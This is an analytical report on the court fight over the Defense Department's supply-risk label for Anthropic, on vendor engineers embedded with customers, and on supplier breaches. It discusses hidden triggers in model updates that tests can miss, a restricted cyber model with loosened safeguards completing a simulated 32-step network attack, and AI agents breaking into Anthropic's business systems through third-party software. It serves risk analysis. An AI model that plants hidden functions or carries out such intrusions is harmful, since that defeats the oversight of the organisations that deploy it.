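Michael's memorandum described Anthropic's limits as an attempt to give itself an "operational veto". The best version of the government's argument holds even if Anthropic is not malicious. A military customer may have to act within minutes, using a model that nobody can fully inspect, from a company that has announced that it disapproves of some lawful uses. If the customer and the company disagree about whether a ban covers a particular operation, the customer needs to know before the operation starts. It is reasonable to choose a supplier with no such reservations.

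The department cited two incidents. In a declaration, Michael described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. That is more generous than a ban with no exceptions, but an officer would understandably not want to call a software company in the middle of an operation.

The other incident was the conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court file, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that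 use, and Michael identified no step anyone at Anthropic had taken to stop it. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job.

Accountability strengthens the government's argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the only outside brief that supported the government in the Washington case. The think tank argued that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It also argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on a vital technology creates a risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

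But "veto" exaggerates what a usage policy can do. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once it was running on the department's networks, so it could not have switched the model off, and the model would have kept running if the department broke the policy. Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, all of which take longer than a raid. A contractual ban could still slow an operation if the department's lawyers or a cautious contractor refused to go ahead, and it would matter more if Anthropic trained a later model to refuse the same work.

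### Anthropic's answer: test the model or buy another

Anthropic replied that it had hidden nothing. Its two limits had been in force throughout the relationship, and the department could test each new model before using it and reject any it disliked. During the talks, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the appeal hearing in May that the government could just decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

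The security-risk label was much more serious for Anthropic than the loss of a contract. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the government's actions meant for them. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic made these forecasts as a party to the litigation, and a court order blocked most of the measures before the forecasts could be tested, but the customers' alarm is credible.

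Avoiding Claude by not buying it is harder than Dunbar made it sound. The department gets much of its software through contractors, and one of them may have built Claude into a product without the department choosing it. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The district court answered that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem, and cited a rule against giving subcontracts to companies that the government has suspended or debarred. However, that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the government would first have had to suspend or debar Anthropic. The government's argument therefore seems stronger than the court allowed. The department could presumably have avoided accusing anyone by listing forbidden models in each new contract, though this would have been slow.

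The argument from testing is also incomplete, because tests can miss a hidden trigger. The government could have argued this, but it offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued for its usage limits openly. The law's history supports her reading. Congress passed it out of concern that a global supply chain had left military systems open to attack, and the department's 2012 instructions described the danger as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

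In her view, opacity might be a reason to be careful with all AI. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect, so opacity could not explain why the department had singled out one company.

The remaining issue was whether Anthropic could be trusted. By the end of the case, the government was arguing that Anthropic's public hostility and its question about the military operation made it more likely to poison a future model. Lin found no reasoning that connected stubbornness in a negotiation to sabotage. She also did not consider a possible bad update an emergency, because the department decides when to install updates. The department had been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

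The procedure was also poor. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering and was negotiating the contract at the time. He explained that a reorganisation had moved the task to his office, but nobody had changed the regulation. The secretary must also decide whether milder measures would be enough and explain that decision to Congress. In six letters to congressional committees, Hegseth said that no milder measure was available but did not discuss any.

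Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by giving the company no chance to respond before acting. The evidence on speech was unusually direct, because Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

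The judge's decision leaves the department free to choose any AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic, provided it does so lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the department

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read section 4713 much more broadly. In their view, the risk can come from any person, and it includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.) On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive. The definition "turns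 on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

The D.C. Circuit relied on the restraints that Anthropic trains into Claude, which made the dispute over remote access almost irrelevant. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour in every new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic may be unable to tamper with an isolated copy, but a military that can never update that copy will soon be using an old model.

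The majority's account of the Maduro episode is weaker. It said that a dispute over whether the contract's bans covered the operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But a deployed model's behaviour doesn't depend on the contract. The department had grounds for two separate concerns, that Anthropic might object and that Claude's training might lead it to refuse, and the majority treated them as one.

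The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of using milder measures. Those would have required examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor, which would have caused delay and uncertainty. This is a sensible answer to the subcontractor problem, but it comes close to treating a milder measure as unavailable whenever it is inconvenient.

The lack of advance notice did not help Anthropic's case either. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, but on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded from this that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. However, Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final, so his refusal in June is poor evidence of what Anthropic might have achieved before he committed himself.

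Anthropic had also pointed out that a department facing an urgent danger was keeping Claude for up to six months. This is less contradictory than it looks, because a customer can sensibly stop adding to a risky system at once but take longer to remove what it already has.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had signalled her view in May, when she called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the statute, should be read in light of the other terms, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its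 stated restrictions.

She also argued that under the majority's definitions, where "manipulate" means control and "deny" means decline to allow, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk. Suppose a mapping company sells the army a licence for 500 users, and its software turns away the 501st. The company is controlling its product to decline a request. The majority's dictionary meanings seem to cover this, although nobody would call it a threat to national security.

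The statute also requires the department to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority deferred heavily to the department on national security, so a contractor would be unwise to rely on these checks. Henderson's most practical warning was that whichever vendor replaces Anthropic will have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

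She did not offer a competing assessment of how far the department should trust the next version of Claude. On her reading, good evidence that Anthropic planned to hide a harmful function in an update would probably still justify exclusion. If an updated Claude openly refused to pilot an armed drone, the department's remedy would be to buy another product, not to exclude Anthropic.

### Where the two courts really disagree

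Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes involved. Lin's statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, which requires some evidence of hostile intent, and she found none. The Washington court only had to find a person who controls what a product will do, and a vendor's description of its training is enough evidence of that. Its majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower law.

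The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts reviewed decisions that Hegseth made on the same day for largely the same reasons. Lin held that the government had retaliated against speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin thought the Constitution required advance notice, but the D.C. Circuit majority thought the need for speed excused the delay in giving it. The courts also disagreed about milder measures, although both statutes require the same finding about them.

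On speech, each court may be right about a different part of what happened. Lin reasoned that Anthropic could not have escaped by signing, because the government later said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract terms. That is a stretch, since Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic that escape. The company's refusal to sign probably explains why the department stopped using Claude, but not the attempt to stop every military supplier from dealing with Anthropic, or the president's order to agencies with no role in defence. Anger at the company's public stand explains both of those rather well. Lin's case included those wider orders, whereas the appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713.

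### The position at the end of November

Neither ruling cancels the other. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force for the department's systems and for contractors' work on them, while Lin's judgment removes the designation under section 3252 and entitles Anthropic to an injunction against the wider orders. A contractor with both military and civilian customers must therefore track where it uses Claude. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. No court has required this, but using one model for all customers may be cheaper than proving that a second model was never used on a defence contract.

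On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law pointed to a narrower purpose.

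The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. In California, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

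### What a private customer can take from the case

A private company has no power to designate its suppliers as security risks, but it doesn't need to because it can stop buying from them. It faces the same uncertainty about what a vendor might do, and the department's experience shows the danger of treating that uncertainty as a single problem. Technical control, contractual limits and trust in future updates are separate questions. The department first disputed contractual limits, then justified its response by alleging technical control, and ended up arguing in court about future updates.

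The customer's own engineers can usually determine what the vendor can reach by examining the network and the access records. The department ran the systems and could have checked before Michael put his claim in a memorandum. However, the customer cannot infer the contract's usage limits from the vendor's level of access. Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivery but still had two firm rules about its use. Another vendor might set hardly any rules for a model it hosts, yet be able to change that model every night.

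Before a company builds on a model, its lawyers and the people who will do the work should compare the vendor's contractual usage limits with everything the company expects to do with the model, including the difficult cases. A security firm might ask whether a test attack on a client's hospital counts as forbidden physical harm, who decides, and how quickly that person can be reached at night. If the vendor will decide only when the case arises, the firm should use something else for urgent work.

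Future updates are the hardest to judge because the customer cannot inspect them yet. The customer can look at the vendor's past behaviour, test each new version and refuse any that fails. Refusing works only for a while, because the old version falls further behind its rivals every month. The customer should use that time to prepare a replacement.

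## What embedded engineers do and what access they hold

A vendor's engineers can still be working in the customer's building, using accounts created by the customer's own administrators, even after the customer has read its contract closely and cut every network connection to the vendor. Vendors describe the engineers' work mostly in job advertisements, which list tasks but rarely permissions, so the customer has to work out what access each task requires.

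### One engagement from start to finish

OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* describes a role that takes a project through discovery, design, building, evaluation, launch and handoff. The engineer connects the model to patient records, insurance claims and other systems, and may travel up to half the time. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) uses the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours a day to paperwork, including prior authorisations (requests for an insurer to approve a treatment before it begins).

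Suppose such a group hires a vendor's engineers to build a tool that drafts these requests. The table shows the access the engineers would ordinarily need and what they would tend to leave behind.

| Stage | Access the engineer needs | What tends to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Interviews, network diagrams, a few sample records | Notes and diagrams on the engineer's laptop |
| Connecting data | Permission to read patient records; an account for the connecting program | The program's account and password |
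| Setting permissions | An administrator's rights, or an administrator who makes changes on request | Rights broader than the finished tool needs |
| Writing instructions and tools | Permission to change code and the model's instructions | Code that only its author understands; passwords stored inside it |
| Testing | Real past cases and the model's answers to them | Copies of patient records in test files |
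| Going live | Permission to install software on working systems | The same permission, kept in case of trouble |
| Support | Records of requests and answers; emergency rights to make repairs | An open account or network connection |
| Handover | Documents and time with the customer's staff | Whatever nobody listed |

Scoping needs the least technical access, but the engineers may learn more from it than from any later stage. They ask clinicians and IT staff where the work goes wrong, and learn which system is too old to update and which password the whole front desk shares.

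To draft a request, the model needs the patient's diagnosis, earlier treatment and the insurer's rules. An engineer therefore writes a program that signs in to the records system through its own account, called a service account. No single person uses this account, so nobody notices when it should be closed. Even if the practices close the engineer's personal account on the engineer's last day, the service account keeps working, and anyone who copied its password may still be able to use it.

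The most important decision about permissions is whose rights the tool uses. If it runs under a service account that can read every record, a receptionist may get an answer drawn from files he or she could not open directly. A safer design checks the user's own rights for every query, but this takes longer to build, and an old records system may not support it. A team with a deadline will be tempted to use one broad account and plan to narrow it later.

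Embedded engineers also work on the model's instructions and tools. An Anthropic job advertisement for government work describes engineers building applications "within customer systems" and delivering MCP servers, sub-agents and skills. An MCP server is a program through which the model reaches a database or another tool. A sub-agent is a further copy of the model that handles part of a job, and a skill is a set of written instructions for a recurring task. Anyone who can edit these components can change what the system does without changing the model. For example, adding a line that tells the tool to attach the full medical history would send insurers far more information than they need, and a check on the weights file would not detect the change.

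Testing requires real cases, because invented ones are usually too tidy. The engineers might give the model several hundred old requests and compare its drafts with the ones that insurers accepted. OpenAI expects its healthcare engineers to define the launch criteria against the customer's thresholds. It also measures their success partly by whether the customer adopts the system, so they have an interest in the system meeting the criteria they help set.

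After launch, something will go wrong that the tests did not cover, such as the tool attaching last year's form for one insurer. To find the cause, an engineer reads the stored requests, which contain patients' details, and may fix the fault directly on the live system. The practices will probably be grateful, and may not think to withdraw the engineer's emergency access once the tool works again.

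Amazon, which runs its own programme of embedded engineers, describes a gradual handover in which the customer's engineers first observe, then help to build and finally operate the system alone. Amazon's team leaves behind trained staff, design documents and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for running and repairing the system).

Even with a good handover, the customer cannot close all the accounts that the engineers created, because the finished tool depends on some of them. The customer has to know what each account does, but the engineers who know best are leaving.

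### The new deployment businesses

Between May and July 2026, four large companies turned this kind of work into separate businesses or divisions. Anthropic was the first. On 4 May it announced a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized companies, with about $1.5 billion in committed capital (Fortune, 2026). The venture took the name Ode in July, according to The State of AI's *Anthropic Goes All In on Services With the Official Launch of Ode* (2026). A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and other partners. Its first acquisition added about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

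Amazon followed on 30 June with a $1 billion unit. Quartz (2026) reported that the unit sends each customer a team of five or six engineers in cycles of about 45 days. Microsoft announced the largest workforce, promising to place 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" with customers and to invest $2.5 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2026) counts salespeople among the 6,000 and says some of the money may come from existing consulting budgets.

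These sums total about $9 billion, but they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is investors' money that it can also use to buy other firms, while Amazon's and Microsoft's are commitments from their own funds. The sums show that the vendors expect installation to be a large business, but they are a poor guide to how many engineers will work in customers' offices next year.

All four launches were for ordinary enterprise work, such as helping a manufacturer or a regional bank use models that anyone can buy. None of the companies mentioned a restricted model in its announcement. A partner in a restricted-access programme might still hire the same engineers, but these businesses do not depend on such programmes.

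On 1 December, at Amazon's annual cloud conference, OpenAI (2026) announced an offer combining cyber models on Amazon Bedrock, credits towards their cost, and joint engineering support. Approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber immediately through the Daybreak Red tier, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) describes the stronger GPT-6.2 Cyber as "coming soon". The engineers come from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the OpenAI Deployment Company, and work inside the customer's Amazon environment.

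The three parts of the offer have different conditions. Only the credits are reserved for essential services. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, so the $25 million fund would cover 500 of them, and the credits expire on 31 March 2027. The engineering support is not tied to the cyber models, but a water company with Daybreak Red approval could presumably combine all three. Outside engineers would then be integrating a model trained to carry out attack requests into the systems that run the company's water supply.

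Such a company would also have staff from up to three employers in its environment. Ode raises a similar question, because Blackstone (2026) describes it as a standalone firm with Anthropic's engineers inside its team. A customer could sign one contract for the model and another for the engineers, then find that some of the engineers don't work for the firm it hired. Before the project starts, the customer should know who employs each engineer and which company is responsible for mistakes.

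### The engineers at the NSA

The best-known placement is at the NSA, which seldom discusses its suppliers. The agency was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations to get Mythos, a restricted model. It first used the model on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources for its June report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from the news site TechCrunch. Many outlets repeated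 the story, but their articles summarise the same report and add no further evidence for it.

The summaries differ on how far the work had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the agency is already using Mythos for offensive operations, while TechRepublic reports that it is beginning to explore that use. Both could describe the same work, since an agency that builds and tests an attack tool has an offensive programme even if it has not yet used the tool against anyone.

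Tom's Hardware reports that the engineers' task was to adapt Mythos for "specialized applications". This could mean writing instructions and connecting the model to the agency's own tools, as in the medical example, or training it further on the agency's data, which would change the weights. The difference matters because an engineer who connects a tool has to know how the tool works, while one who prepares training data might see records of past operations. It is unclear from the public accounts which kind of work they did.

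It is also not known whether the engineers took part in live operations. The distinction between preparing a tool and using it is clear in principle but hard to maintain during support. If the model failed partway through an intrusion into a foreign network, the officer in charge would probably want help from the engineer who had set it up. That engineer might then have to look at the target, the method and the error message together, which would ordinarily count as taking part in the operation.

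The legal basis is also unclear, because the NSA's parent department had excluded Anthropic from its contracts in March. Paganini writes that the agency had an explicit exemption, but gives no source. The department's six-month phase-out might explain why an agency was still using a tool it already had, but it less naturally explains why the agency would bring in engineers to adapt a new one.

Paganini also objects that nobody has confirmed any legal framework or congressional oversight for the arrangement. A person close to Anthropic defended it to the Financial Times by arguing that America's adversaries will build attack systems anyway. That is a fair reason for the NSA to have a model like Mythos, but it does not explain why the vendor's employees should adapt it. The likely reason is that Mythos was only two months old in June, and few people outside Anthropic had much experience with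 it.

### How a vendor without remote access can have staff on site

Anthropic told the courts that it could not reach Claude Gov once the model was running on the Department of Defense's networks. Its engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA, one of the department's agencies. These accounts could both be true even if they described the same model on the same network. They concern different models, however, and it is not publicly known where the NSA ran Mythos.

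A vendor cannot work remotely on an isolated network because the network has no connection to the vendor's computers. An engineer on site instead uses a badge, a computer and an account that the customer issues. The customer can limit the account to a single task or cancel it at short notice.

The engineer's powers depend on the account. An ordinary user's account allows the engineer to send requests and read the answers. With permission to read the logs, the engineer can also see what everyone else has asked. An account with full control of the server might let its holder replace the model or switch it off. A customer that has spent heavily to keep the vendor out of its network can therefore still give a vendor employee all the powers it denied the company.

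The same thing can happen in a commercial cloud. When OpenAI's cyber models arrived on Bedrock in August, Amazon said their design prevented anyone from accessing customers' prompts or outputs, and customers did not have to share data with OpenAI. Since December, OpenAI's engineers have been able to work inside those customers' Amazon environments. Amazon's promise covers the service that runs the model, so it is not breached if a bank keeps its own log of prompts and lets an OpenAI engineer read it.

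*AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원* (최, 2026) reports that customers in the joint programme keep control of their data and systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also makes customers responsible for the permissions they grant. If an engineer has too much access, the customer can reduce it without asking the vendor.

### Divided loyalty

An embedded engineer has to satisfy both the client and the vendor that pays their salary. Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Applied AI (Federal Civilian)* asks engineers to look for new uses of AI throughout an engagement and to champion the company's mission. OpenAI's healthcare engineers do not have to manage the commercial relationship, which probably makes it easier for them to give unwelcome advice.

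The conflict can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose the medical group's requests are failing mainly because three insurers changed their forms, and a clerk with a checklist could fix most of the requests. An engineer who points this out is giving excellent advice, but it may end the project. Hopefully, most engineers would say it anyway. But someone who has spent years building systems with a model will tend to see problems that a model can solve, and a customer with no expert of its own has nobody else to suggest the checklist.

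Classified work makes this problem harder. An engineer at an intelligence agency might see an analyst use the model for something the vendor's usage policy forbids. Reporting it to the vendor could be a crime if the report revealed classified information. If the engineer says nothing, the policy goes unenforced even though one of the vendor's employees knows of the violation. The Department of Defense was already angry that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about a military operation, so it is unlikely to welcome a report from an embedded engineer. The accounts of the NSA placement do not cover what the engineers may tell their employer.

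### What the vendor learns

Vendors openly treat these projects as a source of knowledge. OpenAI's *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes "turning raw customer signal into shipped software". OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a post in Seoul, measures success partly by feedback that changes the company's plans for its products and models. The OpenAI Deployment Company expects to find the solutions that work best and bring them to more organisations.

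Much of this is harmless and benefits customers. An engineer who has learned to connect a model to a common brand of records software will do it faster for the next hospital, just as the first hospital benefited from earlier projects. The danger lies in details specific to one customer, such as an unrepaired flaw or the fact that nobody watches the network on Sundays. Engineers who install a model for finding flaws will see many such details, because the model is designed to produce them.

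A promise not to train on customer data solves only part of this problem. Microsoft says that it will not use customers' data or intellectual property to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry". That wording does not rule out other kinds of training, and it does not cover what an engineer remembers. An engineer who works at one bank and then at its rival will still remember the first bank's plans, even if both banks protect their files carefully.

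Some of the new businesses also have owners with interests in many other companies. The investment and consulting partners of the OpenAI Deployment Company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Ode's backers have a network of hundreds. Goldman Sachs is a founding partner of both ventures. A mid-sized manufacturer may bring in engineers from a firm whose owners also own its competitor, or might one day want to buy the manufacturer. There is no evidence that these investors see customers' information, and a sensible firm would keep it from them. But a customer would normally ask about such interests before hiring a consultant, and has the same reason to ask here.

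### Dependence and lost skill

The engineers' technical advice can make the vendor harder to leave even when the advice is good. OpenAI says its deployment engineers will build for where the company's abilities "are headed", so that customers' systems improve as new models arrive. A customer that accepts this gets a system built around one vendor's future products, which the customer has not seen and might not receive. Microsoft offers models from several developers and warns customers against depending on a single one, though customers would run those models on Microsoft's platform.

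Amazon's engineers install what the company calls a semantic layer in the customer's own account. It connects the customer's databases and maps how their contents relate, and AI agents use this map in their work. Amazon argues that expertise stored in code is not lost when an employee leaves. This is an advantage over a system understood mainly by one consultant. However, the customer's knowledge of its own business is then stored in a form built for Amazon's cloud, and moving it elsewhere could be a large project.

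A customer may have no staff who could learn to run the system. Anthropic's venture is for companies that lack "the in-house resources to build and run frontier deployments", and it offers them long-term support. For a community bank with four computer staff, this may be the only realistic way to use the model. But it is then unclear who would take over from the engineers, and if the bank never hires anyone who could, their departure will be a problem whenever it happens.

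Amazon promises that its customers will be self-sufficient when a deployment ends, and its sequence of observing, helping and operating is a sensible way to teach. But a 45-day cycle is short for people who also have their usual jobs to do. CIO Dive reports that Amazon wants AI agents to keep running in the customer's business after the engineers finish their initial work. Staff could then be in charge of a system that agents mostly maintain, and might get little practice until the agents fail.

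The loss is easy to miss because nothing breaks at first. At the medical group, the tool drafts the group's requests, the engineer fixes the occasional fault, and the clerk who used to know each insurer's rules moves to another job. A year later the process is faster, but nobody at the practices could do it by hand. IBM's customers were in a similar position at the end of the 1960s, when they discovered how much programming IBM's staff had been doing for them.

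### The case for having the engineers there

Governments have used contractors for secret work for decades, and most of the risks described here are familiar to them. A cleared contractor has passed a background check, has a legal duty to protect secrets and can go to prison for breaching that duty. Palantir's engineers have worked beside soldiers and analysts for years while Palantir sold the software. Seen this way, six Anthropic engineers at the NSA are a small addition to a large, well-understood workforce.

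Security clearances address the risk to secrecy better than the risks of biased advice and dependence on the vendor. A clearance is a judgement about whether a person can keep secrets, and there is no particular reason to think an AI company's employees are worse at this than anyone else's. But a clearance does not make someone neutral about their employer's product. Palantir's history doesn't remove that concern, since its customers also bought software and advice from the same company. Most of the new deployment businesses serve hospitals, banks and manufacturers, which have no clearance system and must rely on contracts and their own checks.

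Without an embedded engineer, the person installing a model is often inexperienced. A hospital's IT staff may run its systems very well but never have connected a model to patient records. They could easily choose a single service account with broad access, store its password in the code and test the tool on twenty easy cases. An engineer who has done the job many times is more likely to anticipate these mistakes. The vendor's staff will also know about recent faults in the model that are not yet documented.

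The experience of whoever sets up the model matters even more with a restricted cyber model, because its safeguards are deliberately looser than a public model's. Paganini reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. A beginner who gives such a model the wrong network address, or permission to act when it should only observe, could damage the systems they meant to protect.

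For a water company with two security staff, the vendor's engineers are probably the smaller risk during the first installation. The balance shifts over time because, by the second year, the hardest installation work is over, the engineers know more about the company's weaknesses, and its own staff may have stopped learning. A large bank that already employs people to test its defences can take the engineers for a few weeks and let its own staff do most of the building. The NSA also has plenty of skilled people, so it should have needed less outside help with Mythos as they learned the model.

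## Breaches and failures that came through a supplier

None of the cases below involves an embedded AI engineer harming a customer. This is only slightly reassuring, because most of the businesses that place such engineers are less than a year old, and an intelligence agency that caught an engineer misusing an account would probably not announce it. For now, customers have to judge the risk by analogy with cases in which other outsiders had access to important systems. For each case, a customer should ask whose access made the incident possible, what that access reached, how anyone noticed and which control was missing.

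### A contractor's account and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private online forum began using it without permission. They got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The credentials were apparently not enough, because the group also had to find the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed its location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI.

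Tom's Hardware reported that Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool from another developer. A Glasswing partner could have read all of its agreement with Anthropic without learning that the contractor or Mercor existed. Both were fourth parties to the partner, and LiteLLM's developers were further removed.

The group gained access to the model itself. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. Members used Mythos regularly, but an anonymous person familiar with the matter said they did not use it for cybersecurity work. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the person's account, but they can only prove that the group had access to the model, not what it did with it.

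Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, two weeks after it began, when the group could still use the model. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that its own monitoring had not flagged the access. Anthropic revoked it within a week, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies. The bulletin reports three unauthorised users, but it also dates the model's release a week late, so its details may be unreliable.

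The contractor's employee may well have been entitled to test some of Anthropic's models. Apparently, there was no check on whether that person was entitled to use this one, and no alert when unexpected people used it. Without those controls, keeping a model's location secret protects it only until someone guesses the location.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Small individual risks do add up across a group that large. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing or lending it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Nobody knows the true rate. But this leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented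 it.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's office software

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents got in through ordinary third-party software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither company named the suppliers.

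Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that these systems held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. The two accounts are mostly compatible on the facts, and the companies differ mainly over how much those facts matter.

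Contact details could matter more than model weights to a customer with vendor engineers on site. Someone who knows which Anthropic employee deals with which manager at a bank can write a convincing message asking the bank to reopen an old account. There is no sign that anybody did this, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day, according to a statement quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. That wording leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to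 data to a minimum.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic sells security products and would like the breach to seem minor. Cathedral sells security to the government, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Its co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Department of Defense's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

The two accounts also differ on how long the work took. Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours, while Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both can be true if the 12 hours cover only the route through the suppliers. That would mean the office software around Anthropic's own was breached in less than 12 hours, after Anthropic's own had withstood several days of attack.

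The missing control was probably a tighter limit on what each connected product could reach, though it is hard to be sure without knowing the flaws. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, security chief of Cognition, which bought Windsurf, called the risk of connecting outside applications a huge problem for everyone. A customer that asks its AI vendor only about the model's security will not learn about the security of the vendor's other systems, such as payroll.

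### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Department of Defense's computer systems. The practice had gone on for nearly a decade. Only US citizens with security clearances may handle the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", cleared Americans who oversaw the foreign engineers' work to prevent spying and sabotage.

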